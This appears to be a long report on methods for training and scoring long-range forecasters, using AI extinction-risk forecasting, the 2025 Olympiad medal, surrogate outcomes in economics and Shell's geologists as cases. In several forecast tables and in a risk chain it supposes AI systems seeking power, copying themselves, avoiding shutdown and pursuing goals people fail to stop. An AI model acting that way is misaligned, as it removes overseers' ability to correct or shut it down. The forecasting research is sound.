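| Strict (the target itself, early) | 0.5% | 100% | 9.0% | 5% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Loose (something the target requires) | 90% | 10.6% | 0% | 100% | 11% | 1.2% |

On average, the strict proxy is nearly as informative as the moderate one, but almost all of its value comes from an outcome with a 1-in-200 chance. The rest of the time, forecasters wait five years and lower their estimate from 9.5% to 9.0%. The moderate proxy is much better for training because either answer changes the forecast noticeably.

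### Who writes the question and who supplies the numbers

Tereick proposes that subject experts write the proxy questions and forecasters supply the probabilities. Experts, in this account, are people who can tell more possible futures apart. Someone who has never heard of a technical milestone can't ask whether it will happen. Good forecasters can put sensible probabilities on possibilities once someone has described them, but a person with one of these abilities doesn't necessarily have the other.

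Forecasters give p, a and b, and the organiser calculates sensitivity and specificity from them. It's easy to confuse a with sensitivity. In the example, a is 20%, the share of futures with the proxy that reach the target. Sensitivity is 63%, the share of futures reaching the target that have the proxy.

The organiser can pay the expert straight away, based on how much uncertainty the forecasts imply the answer will remove. Alternatively, the organiser can pay for reducing disagreement between forecasters. These two rewards are not equivalent, although Tereick had guessed they would be. Suppose two people give a target event 5% and 15%, both give the proxy event a 30% chance, and both would double their estimate for the target if the proxy happened. Each expects to learn something from the answer, but a "yes" would widen the gap between them from 10 points to 20. Averaged over both possible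 answers, their expected squared gap rises from 100 to about 143.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed the Evidence Ratio, a measure that combines the two aims. It takes the difference between the average forecast on the distant question if the early answer is "yes" and if it is "no", and divides it by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. In one illustration, the early question is whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030. The forecast chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The paper contrasts this with asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, where the growth forecast is 15% either way.

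The ratio leaves out how likely the early event is, so a near-impossible event could score very well. In their advice to question writers, Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction but which they give a chance below 0.001%. Deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but barely change the risk. The best questions lie somewhere between these extremes. The ratio is also higher when forecasters agree, even if they agree on a link that doesn't exist.

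### Conditional trees for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe the process:

1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change their estimate of the risk most. The team offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the best questions.
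2. The team turned these ideas into 75 questions, most of them with full rules for resolving them.
3. Eight superforecasters gave snap judgments on the questions, at about a minute each, to help choose which to study further.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions. Eleven experts, nearly all of them worried about AI, each rated a few.

Some questions combined several conditions. Requiring all of them, with "and", can turn several weak signals into a stronger one. Requiring any one of them, with "or", helps when a strong signal would miss too many of the routes to the target. Eight of the ten AI safety questions that combined different themes used "and".

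The ranking was based on the share of uncertainty that each answer would remove, measured with the logarithmic score. The table shows the averages for some of the questions. The last question in the table came from Metaculus.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million unintended deaths, and a panel finds that the response hasn't reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
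| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think small groups could soon afford to make an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, experts find it very hard to make AI safe, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
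| No AI is both generally capable and, by expert judgment, reliably safe | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Most of these numbers are tiny. By the same logarithmic measure, the moderate proxy in the invented example removes 7.9%, more than any question did for the superforecasters. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged from no change in the risk to a risk one and a half times as high. Their average starting risk was 0.25%, so an increase by half would bring it to less than 0.4%.

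Some of the larger numbers depend on one person. One superforecaster thought the 2030 question about people being shut out had a 0.5% chance of resolving yes, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Learning the answer would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty about extinction. The average for the other seven is about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

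Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were still, on average, nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best of the ten popular questions removed 0.28% of the uncertainty, and one about chess removed practically none. Forecasting websites don't select questions for how informative they are, so their questions are easy to beat, but anyone looking for ready-made proxies is likely to start there.

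Experts found questions with later deadlines much more informative, at 5.9% on average compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. This is a problem for a training programme, which needs the early ones. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, another project of the institute, people worried about AI cared most about questions on making AI safe, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A programme should therefore ask its own trainees for a and b, since a proxy that would change an expert's mind may not change theirs.

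All these ratings measure how much people expect to change their minds. They don't show that the early events make extinction more likely, or that people will update as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has also opened four of the questions to the public, with forecasts of extinction conditional on each answer.

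### What the Olympiad gold medal should have changed

Tereick's proxy question has already resolved. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had thought this very unlikely.

After a "yes", we multiply the odds of the target by the proxy's chance in futures that reach the target divided by its chance in futures that don't (sensitivity divided by one minus specificity). Suppose that in 2022 someone gave superhuman AI by 2072 a 50% chance, and gave a gold medal by 2027 a 15% chance if AI was on course for the target and 5% if it wasn't. The medal should triple their odds, which moves them from 50% to 75%. Someone who gave the medal a 10% chance in both cases should have been just as surprised by it but should still say 50%, because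 surprise alone doesn't justify changing a forecast of the target.

How much a result should change a forecast also depends on when the forecast was made. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal added little to what close observers already knew. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Google had announced in May that its model had solved a problem rated 30 in a similar American contest, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The new achievement was reliability, because the models had only one attempt and made no logical errors. So a forecaster who had followed every release should already have made most of the large change that the medal justified for someone who had ignored the field since 2022.

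Epoch AI had also explained before the contest what different results would mean, which is good practice for anyone using a proxy. Its *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* said that a medal for a language model would show improvement at writing proofs, but creative solutions would be much bigger news. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, usually the hardest two. Both models then solved problem 3, but it was unusually easy that year, with a rating of 25. Explaining away a surprise is always a little suspicious. Chen's ratings give this explanation some outside support, though it would have been better to set the threshold beforehand as a rating instead of a problem number.

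The mathematician Daniel Litt also warned against reading too much into the medal. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed likely obstacles to AI doing such research on its own, including long-term planning and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might soon be solved or might already have been.

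Tereick had suggested that an early gold medal might alarm many people and reduce disagreement about AI. It's hard to tell whether it did, because other AI results kept coming out at the same time. People who agreed that the medal had been won could still disagree about what followed from it. A forecaster who writes down a and b before the proxy resolves at least can't adjust the link afterwards to protect a favourite conclusion.

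### Surrogate outcomes in medicine and economics

Medical researchers have long used proxies, called surrogate outcomes, to avoid waiting for results. In a talk on the subject, the economist Bernard gives the example of an operation to remove a tumour. Researchers measure the operation's effect on tumour size, look up how tumour size relates to death rates, and combine the two to estimate the effect on life expectancy. This works if the operation affects survival only through tumour size.

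Social programmes usually work through many channels. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore developed a method that combines many short-term outcomes into one "surrogate index". The method needs an experiment with short-term results and a separate dataset, such as a household survey, that records both short-term and long-term outcomes. Researchers use the separate dataset to build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones and people's background, then apply the model to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for people who received the treatment minus the average for people who didn't.

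For example, suppose a scheme raises the share of pupils who finish school from 60% to 70%. In the survey, 40% of people who finished school went to university, compared with 10% of those who didn't. The predicted effect on university attendance is 10% × 30%, or three percentage points. That is correct only under these assumptions:

- The scheme affects university attendance only by helping pupils finish school. If it also pays university fees, the estimate will be too low.
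- Nothing missing from the data affects both outcomes. If ambitious pupils are likelier to finish school and to go to university, the 30-point gap partly reflects ambition.
- The link between finishing school and attending university is the same in the survey as in the experiment.

Bernard tested the method on two trials in Colombia that paid families to keep children in school. The trials had followed pupils for 12 years, so the true long-term effects were known. Bernard hid the long-term results of one trial and predicted them with a model built on the other. When the model included all the short-term outcomes, its predictions always fell within the 95% confidence interval of the true result, often close to the centre.

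The method did much worse with fewer surrogates. When Bernard used only secondary-school enrolment, it predicted almost no effect on university-level education, far from the trial's result. Adding data on dropping out and repeating a year didn't help, and adding school graduation hardly helped. Nearly all the predictive power came from whether pupils had entered university-level education by the eighth year. One of the schemes paid a $300 bonus for doing that, so it is unsurprising that secondary-school records didn't capture its effect.

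Bernard concluded that the method works over four or five years but works poorly at around ten. Even the good results came from a fairly easy test. Two of the three schemes had almost no long-term effect, which is easy to predict when the short-term effects are also close to zero. The model also came from a very similar trial in the same country. The best surrogate was very close to the target and became available eight years into a 12-year wait. The experts in the conditional trees study likewise got most of their information from questions with late deadlines.

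AI forecasters have a harder problem than doctors or economists. A doctor can check whether tumour measurements predict survival by studying thousands of patients who have since died. AI forecasters have no set of past cases to show whether an AI winning a mathematics medal predicts that AI will later become superhuman, so they have to infer the link from argument and comparison with other technologies.

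### How a good proxy goes bad

A proxy can lose its value when developers start aiming for it. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an investor recalls that Olympiad gold was already on OpenAI's slides in 2021. Suppose that in the invented example, developers' efforts make the proxy happen in half of the futures where it otherwise wouldn't have, without affecting the target. The proxy's chance rises from 30% to 65%, and its specificity falls from 73% to 37%. A "yes" now raises the target's probability only from 9.5% to 11.9%, and learning the answer removes 1.3% of the uncertainty, down from 5.5%. Forecasters can watch for this by comparing the proxy with similar tests that developers have focused on less. If scores rise only on the famous test, forecasters should bring a and b closer together.

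A system can also pass by a route that has little to do with the target. AlphaProof only does mathematics, and it solved its hardest problem in 2024 with a long, tedious case analysis. Epoch AI gave it a 70% chance of gold in 2025, almost entirely through solutions of that kind. Such a medal would have resolved Tereick's question as "yes" but provided little evidence about performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The actual route to gold was more relevant. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model used general-purpose techniques and was not built for the Olympiad. It also worked without tools or internet access. A question writer who cares about the route should make it part of the question, for example by requiring the same system to pass tests in law and biology.

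The hardest failure to detect is when a forecaster predicts the proxy well but misjudges what it implies about the target. Suppose two forecasters both give a proxy event a 30% chance, and both give the target a 5% chance if the proxy event doesn't happen. If it does happen, one gives the target 20% and the other 60%. Their overall forecasts for the target are 9.5% and 21.5%, but they will get identical scores when the proxy resolves. They could agree on a hundred such proxies, build up excellent records, and still differ by more than a factor of two on the target, and their scores wouldn't show which of them understands the link between proxy and target.

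## Making conditional forecasts and holding people to them

The forecasters who said 20% and 60% each gave a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. They thereby stated how far their belief should move if the condition comes true. When the condition resolves, an organiser can ask for a new forecast and compare it with the conditional one, decades before the target question has an answer. The comparison tests whether people change their minds as they said they would, but those who do may still be wrong about how the two events are related.

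### When a promised 20% turns out to be 11%

Suppose a forecaster gives the target a 20% chance if the condition happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. They give the condition a 30% chance, so their overall forecast for the target is 9.5%. The condition then happens, and their new forecast for the target is 11%.

They have moved 1.5 percentage points out of a promised 10.5. Measured in odds, they had said the condition would multiply the odds of the target by about 2.4, and their odds have risen by a factor of less than 1.2. We can fairly infer that the 20% was wrong, that the 11% is wrong, or that something else has happened to make the target less likely. We can't infer from the numbers alone that the forecaster is stubborn, because there are several honest excuses:

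- **Other news.** To bring 20% down to 11%, other news must have halved the odds. On its own it would have taken the original 9.5% down to about 5%. The forecaster should be able to name the news and agree that, without the condition, they would now be at about 5%.
- **A weak version of the condition.** The 20% was an average over all the ways the condition could come true. If the condition was a mathematics medal and a system that only does mathematics won it, a smaller move is reasonable.
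- **Second thoughts.** The forecaster may decide that the 20% was careless. That is honest, but the other numbers then have to change too. With 11% in place of 20%, the original forecast should have been 6.8%, unless the 5% was also too low.

"I saw it coming" is a poor excuse. Anticipation explains a small jump on the day but not a low forecast afterwards.

One shortfall proves little, since other news may explain it. But other news should push forecasts up as well as down, so a consistent forecaster's new forecasts should match the promised numbers on average. If someone's forecasts move only a fifth of the promised distance on average, over 20 conditions on unrelated subjects, they are exaggerating their conditional forecasts, even if each excuse sounds good.

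A programme could run the exercise like this:

1. Write the condition with a deadline and rules for resolving it. Ask for the chance of the condition and for the target's probability now, if the condition happens, and if it doesn't.
2. Ask what the forecaster imagines happening if the condition comes true, and which versions of it would leave them unmoved.
3. Record the target forecast every few months, so that the effect of other news is visible.
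4. When the condition resolves, ask for a new forecast before showing the old numbers. Then ask for a written explanation of any gap.

Organisers shouldn't pay forecasters for updating as they promised. A forecaster who is paid for moving to a promised 20% will report 20% whatever they believe, or will promise only tiny changes.

Sarma and colleagues recommend a looser commitment for governments, which they call triggers for reassessment. For example, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems could complete multi-week software projects on their own. The trigger determines when planners must revise their assumptions but not by how much, so they could comply by changing a date by a month.

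### Only one branch is ever scored

Once the condition happens, the 20% becomes an ordinary forecast of the target, and someone can eventually score it. Nobody can ever score the 5%, because it assumed the condition would not happen. Before the condition resolves, the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will ever score the 20%. The less likely a condition is, the less a forecaster risks by making a dramatic forecast that depends on it.

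A forecaster's overall probability for an outcome must equal the average of their probabilities with and without the condition, weighted by how likely each case is. Someone who gives the outcome a 5% chance overall, but gives the condition a 30% chance and the outcome a 20% chance if the condition is met, has contradicted themselves, since 0.3 × 20% is already 6%.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, had to deal with the missing branch when they tested how well AI models choose conditions. For each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, a model proposed an early question that should resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after the answer. They could not see what the price would have done after the opposite answer, so they could not calculate the value of any single question. They could estimate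 the average value of a model's questions, by scoring each move from an old probability p to a new one p′ as

p′ log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p))

This score, averaged over both branches, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The promised move from 9.5% to 20% would have scored 0.072 bits (a unit of information), while the actual move to 11% scored 0.002, about a fortieth as much.

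Even the strongest of the eight models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Market prices and people's forecasts move all the time for unrelated reasons, which is why step 3 above matters.

Trainees can also practise on pairs of questions that both resolve within months, such as whether a bill will pass a committee by March and, if it does, whether it will become law by September. If each condition has a 30% chance of happening, about 30 out of a hundred forecasts that assume it happens can be scored. Trainers can use these scores to test whether a person can judge links between events, though only over short horizons.

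### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the dispute.

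The participants and organisers suggested about 250 conditions, most of which would resolve by 2030. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four in-depth questions. The table gives median forecasts for some of the conditions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Condition, by 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned: catastrophe if yes, if no | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes, if no |
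|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
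| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

The first condition reduced disagreement the most. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a sceptic who forecast 0.2% and a concerned participant who forecast 22.9%. The gap between them grows from 22.7 points to about 30 if evaluators find the dangerous abilities, and shrinks to about 19 if they don't. The report puts the expected narrowing at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap (the figure is 1.0 if the two gaps are weighted directly by the pair's combined 22% forecast that evaluators will find the abilities).

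Even that narrowing depends on whose probabilities we use. The concerned forecaster gives the condition a 31.5% chance, and on that figure the expected gap doesn't shrink. The sceptic gives it 15%, and so expects the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points, almost entirely because the concerned forecaster will lower their forecast. Consistent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to move in a particular direction, only those of people they disagree with.

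Over the two months, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said their reason was the growing political attention to AI, which they got from the news and not from the sceptics' arguments.

Those three participants are also the study's best evidence on whether people update as they say they will. Concerned participants had often expected policy changes to make little difference to their forecasts, yet one of the three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because of that political attention. Rosenberg and colleagues think this looks inconsistent, but the evidence comes from only a handful of people, and the political attention was broader than any single policy on the list.

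Conditional forecasts can also be unstable. One question supposed that AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the later one much deadlier. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe in that case at 37%, well above their usual forecast. On a version they considered for about an hour, the median was 17%, below their usual forecast. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. A programme that plans to hold people to their conditional forecasts should therefore give them more than ten minutes to think. Rosenberg and colleagues note there is little evidence on whether anyone is accurate at such forecasts.

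One problem is that people can interpret the same condition differently. If the condition is that an AI resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture it defying governments, while a sceptic pictures behaviour that only technically meets the wording. They could give very different conditional forecasts and still react the same way to the same event.

Small shifts in belief may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

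### Breaking the outcome into steps

Instead of attaching one condition to a distant outcome, a forecaster can break the outcome into a chain of steps and give each a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones have happened. A chain for an AI catastrophe might go like this:

1. AI surpasses people at most mental work.
2. Companies and governments let it act with little supervision.
3. Some of these systems pursue goals that conflict with ours.
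4. People fail to stop them in time.
5. The result is a catastrophe.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the five steps' probabilities, which is 33% if each is 0.8 and 59% if each is 0.9. Few people could defend 0.8 over 0.9 for any of these steps, and it would take roughly a hundred resolved questions to find out that someone's 80% forecasts should have been 90%. Unrelated errors of this size would partly cancel, leaving the product wrong by a factor of about 1.3. But someone who is too optimistic about AI in general will probably be too optimistic at every step, making the product wrong by a factor of 1.8.

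Forgetting that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened can cause a larger error. Suppose all five steps will happen if AI progress stays fast and none will if it doesn't, and the chance of fast progress is 50%. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance. Multiplying the five gives about 3%, but the chance that all five happen is 50%.

A long period can also be treated as a chain, with each year as a step. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, independent from year to year. The chance of getting through a century without a nuclear war is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the risk over the century is about 63%. People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, the risk over the century is about 39%.

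The best reason to build a chain of conditional forecasts is that it shows where people disagree. In the adversarial collaboration, participants estimated the chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. That question is close to the first step in the chain, and they agreed on it almost exactly, so their dispute must be about later steps. Different specialists can also estimate different steps, and the early steps may resolve soon enough to give some feedback. Many of the sceptics already thought in chains, and three named the number of things that would have to go wrong as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

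The main objection is that a chain covers only one route to the outcome. An AI catastrophe might come from people misusing an obedient system, for instance, which skips step 3. If the five steps give 33%, and some other route has a 20% chance in the remaining futures, the total is 46%. People also tend to get lower answers the more finely they divide a chain. Someone who assigns 0.9 to each of five steps gets 59%, but if they split each step in two and still assign 0.9 every time, they get 35%.

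The concerned group reversed the sceptics' argument, saying that survival needs many things to go right. If survival takes five steps at 0.8 each, its probability is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%, twice what the first chain gave with the same numbers. One participant summed up the best argument on each side in almost the same words, saying that extinction "looks conjunctive" and so does non-extinction. A forecaster should therefore build both chains. If each comes to 33%, the remaining 34% is the probability of futures that neither chain covers, unless some of the steps are wrong.

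Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about how to treat long arguments about the future. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory with several steps, while sceptics can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. Both points seem partly right, but a long argument can lead to the conclusion that something will happen easily, because the number of steps in an argument isn't the number of events the outcome requires.

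### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from the pandemic to explain why conditional forecasts make poor policy advice. Suppose we ask forecasters how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks for at least three months, and how many if it doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore still predict more deaths with a mandate.

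Invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths with a mandate | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Deaths without one | 600,000 | 200,000 |

The mandate saves lives in either case. But the correct conditional forecasts are 430,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 280,000 if there isn't, because a mandate is a sign that the wave is probably severe.

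To isolate the policy's effect, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that the government adopts it immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. Forecasters then don't have to consider what would lead politicians to adopt it. In the example, the forecast supposing an immediate mandate is 325,000 deaths. Karger and colleagues compare this with an ordinary forecast, here 355,000. The difference of 30,000 understates the lives the mandate would save, because the ordinary forecast already includes some chance of a mandate. They also mention asking forecasters to suppose that the government does not adopt the policy immediately. That forecast would be 400,000 deaths, which gives the true saving of 75,000 lives.

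These questions usually can't be scored, because they suppose something the government may not do. Karger and colleagues instead rewarded forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecasts.

The same problem arises with AI. The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration would put the probability of catastrophe at 18% if the United States adopts at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, and at 28% if it doesn't. The ten-point gap is not an estimate of the policies' effect, since governments might pass them because AI had become alarming, or because they were already handling the risk well for other reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took into account what adoption would suggest about these conditions.

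The plain conditional is the right question for checking whether people update as promised, since the forecaster will see the event together with whatever brought it about. A question meant to help choose a policy should instead suppose that the policy is adopted immediately. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to show how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, which also requires this causal wording. A programme should mark every question as one kind or the other, because trainees who mix them up will look inconsistent when they aren't.

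### Betting reputations

Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the issues that divide them. Each side states in advance how likely it thinks some piece of evidence is, and the ratio of the two probabilities determines how far the result should shift opinion towards one side.

The question about AI copying itself shows how such a bet could work. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 1%. If it happens, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally should become 96% confident in the concerned group's picture of AI in 2030. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to 43%, because the concerned group didn't expect it to happen either. But the groups' main dispute is about 2100, and on that question a sceptic who lost the bet and kept every promise would go from 0.1%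 to 1%, still far below the other side.

Nobody can force the loser of such a bet to admit being wrong. One way to avoid admitting it is to dispute whether the event really counted. During the collaboration, one sceptic listed five reasons why a "yes" on this question need not be alarming, including that the AI might only barely have the abilities. Listing exceptions beforehand is much better than discovering them afterwards, but with enough exceptions, no outcome could settle the bet.

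It is also unclear who could bet on behalf of a school of thought. When its members' estimates on the same question range from 6% to 90%, most of them can say they never held the estimate that lost. Losing face also hurts only in front of people whose opinion matters to the loser. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate of the risk at all if leading AI safety researchers had halved theirs, so criticism from that side would probably bother a sceptic little.

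Tetlock and colleagues suggest using scorecards, named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, to encourage people to honour their bets. Lakatos distinguished theories that successfully predict new facts from theories that their supporters keep patching after each failure. Such a scorecard could list every bet a school of thought had lost, what its members said afterwards, and whether their next forecasts changed. It would need a referee whom both sides accept and somebody to maintain it until 2030 or later. A training programme can more easily hold individuals to their bets, because it already has their names, their numbers and their lists of exceptions. It can also require anyone who wants to stay on the panel to provide a new forecast and a written explanation.

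## Practising on the past with the answers hidden

Hindcasting means forecasting a past outcome using only what people knew before it. A trainee can forecast 2015 using documents from 1990 and check the answers the same day. No other substitute for waiting gives real answers at a horizon of 25 years. The difficulty is that the answers can reach the trainee through memory, the documents or the choice of questions.

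### How to run an exercise

For a target question 25 years away, an organiser could proceed like this:

1. Choose a starting date at least 25 years ago, preferably at random. An organiser who chooses freely may pick a date just before something famous.
2. Collect newspapers, statistics and expert reports from before that date. Use the statistics as first published, because agencies revise them later.
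3. Take the questions from those documents, and add deadlines and rules for resolving them. The person who writes the questions shouldn't look up the answers.
4. Ask trainees what they already know or suspect about each answer. Then collect their probabilities and reasons.
5. Reveal the answers only when all the forecasts are in. A trainee who learns that oil became expensive can adjust a forecast of car sales, which nobody forecasting 2050 can do.
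6. Score the forecasts beside the base rate, and score the questions that trainees recognised separately.

Questions with the same starting date share the same history, so one unexpected event can make the forecasts on all of them wrong. Ten questions from each of six dates are a better test than sixty from a single date.

### Shell's geologists

The best-known success of this method comes from the oil industry. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, Royal Dutch/Shell was concerned in the early 1970s that its young geologists predicted oil and gas too confidently, which cost the company millions of dollars in dry wells. As people usually tell the story, Shell gave them files on past wells with the results removed. The geologists stated a probability of oil for each well, then saw what the drilling had found, and became well calibrated on new wells.

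The story goes back to the management writers Russo and Schoemaker, and it is usually told without the number of geologists or their scores before and after. Shell's own records are less favourable. *Comparison of Predrilling Predictions with Post-Drilling Outcomes, Using Shell's Prospect Appraisal System* (Sluijk and Parker, 1984) checked forecasts from a computer simulation that Shell had used since 1975. Geologists entered a probability for each thing a successful well needs, including a supply of oil or gas, a trap to collect it, rock to hold it and a seal to keep it in. The program updated the estimates for the supply and the seal with equations based on worldwide data from past cases, and those forecasts turned out fairly well. The geologists were seriously overconfident about the rock and the trap, for which the program had no such equations.

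Errors on two parts are enough to spoil the whole forecast. Suppose the geologists correctly give the supply and the seal a 70% chance each, but give the rock and the trap 80% each when 60% would be right. Multiplying the four gives a 31% chance of success, but only 18% of such wells will succeed.

These results suggest that much of the improvement credited to practice in the story came from statistics on past cases. A programme might gain as much from giving trainees a good base rate as from having them guess and then see the answer. The results don't show that the training failed, because Sluijk and Parker don't compare trained geologists with untrained ones.

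### Forecasting trials with unpublished results

Trainees can't remember an answer that hasn't been published. The economist Bernard, who had tested surrogate outcomes on trials in Colombia, planned to use this fact to score long-range forecasts quickly, and described the plan in a Manifund funding request, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. Seven randomised trials of social programmes had produced early results, typically after two years, and their results from years five to ten were due soon. Someone who knows only the two-year result and predicts the ten-year result is in effect making an eight-year forecast, but gets the answer within months.

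Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people: experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public. The forecasters and academics both did better than the public. The forecasters beat the academics on a logarithmic score that used the whole range of outcomes they considered possible, but the two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate. The forecasters therefore seem to have been better at judging how wrong they might be. All three groups were overconfident, the forecasters least.

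Neither experienced forecasters nor academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting practice, details of the programme or information about the place, but found no evidence that any of these improved accuracy. The Good Judgment Project's training had improved forecasts of world events by about a tenth, so either that benefit doesn't extend to this kind of question or brief advice is much less effective than a course.

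Bernard also wanted to learn how forecasting accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Seven trials are too few to give a general rate of decline, because a ten-year trial differs from a five-year one in programme and country as well as length. If the effects of social programmes usually fade, later results could even be easier to predict, since zero would be a good guess.

The design leaks some information. Participants couldn't know what had happened in the trials, but they could know how each country's economy had done in the meantime, which someone forecasting eight years ahead would have to predict. The group of experienced forecasters was also small. Bernard had been 75% sure of recruiting 30 if the project was funded. It was, but Bernard missed the target, spent only $1,100 of the $3,000 and admitted being significantly overconfident.

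### Economic ranges at 10, 25 and 50 years

Formulas can be tested on much longer stretches of the past than people can, because people already know about events such as the Second World War. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on ten economic quantities, using data from 7 to 18 countries for each quantity. That gave them 136 series of annual data, each covering roughly 150 years.

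They began with the first 48 years of a series, for example 1871 to 1918 for economic growth. Each model used those years to produce a range with a 68% chance of containing average growth over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out.

The table shows, for the typical (median) series, how often the outcome fell within the range. "Steady" quantities, such as growth and inflation, tend to return to an average. "Drifting" ones, such as interest rates and exchange rates, can move away for decades. The last column gives the spread of the middle half of the results.

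| Quantity | What the model assumes | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Middle half at 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Each year is independent | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13–59% |
| Steady | Departures from the average fade gradually | 70% | 66% | 54% | 28–80% |
| Drifting | Departures from the average fade gradually | 55% | 40% | 31% | 24–50% |
| Drifting | There is no pull back to an average | 70% | 72% | 78% | 44–89% |

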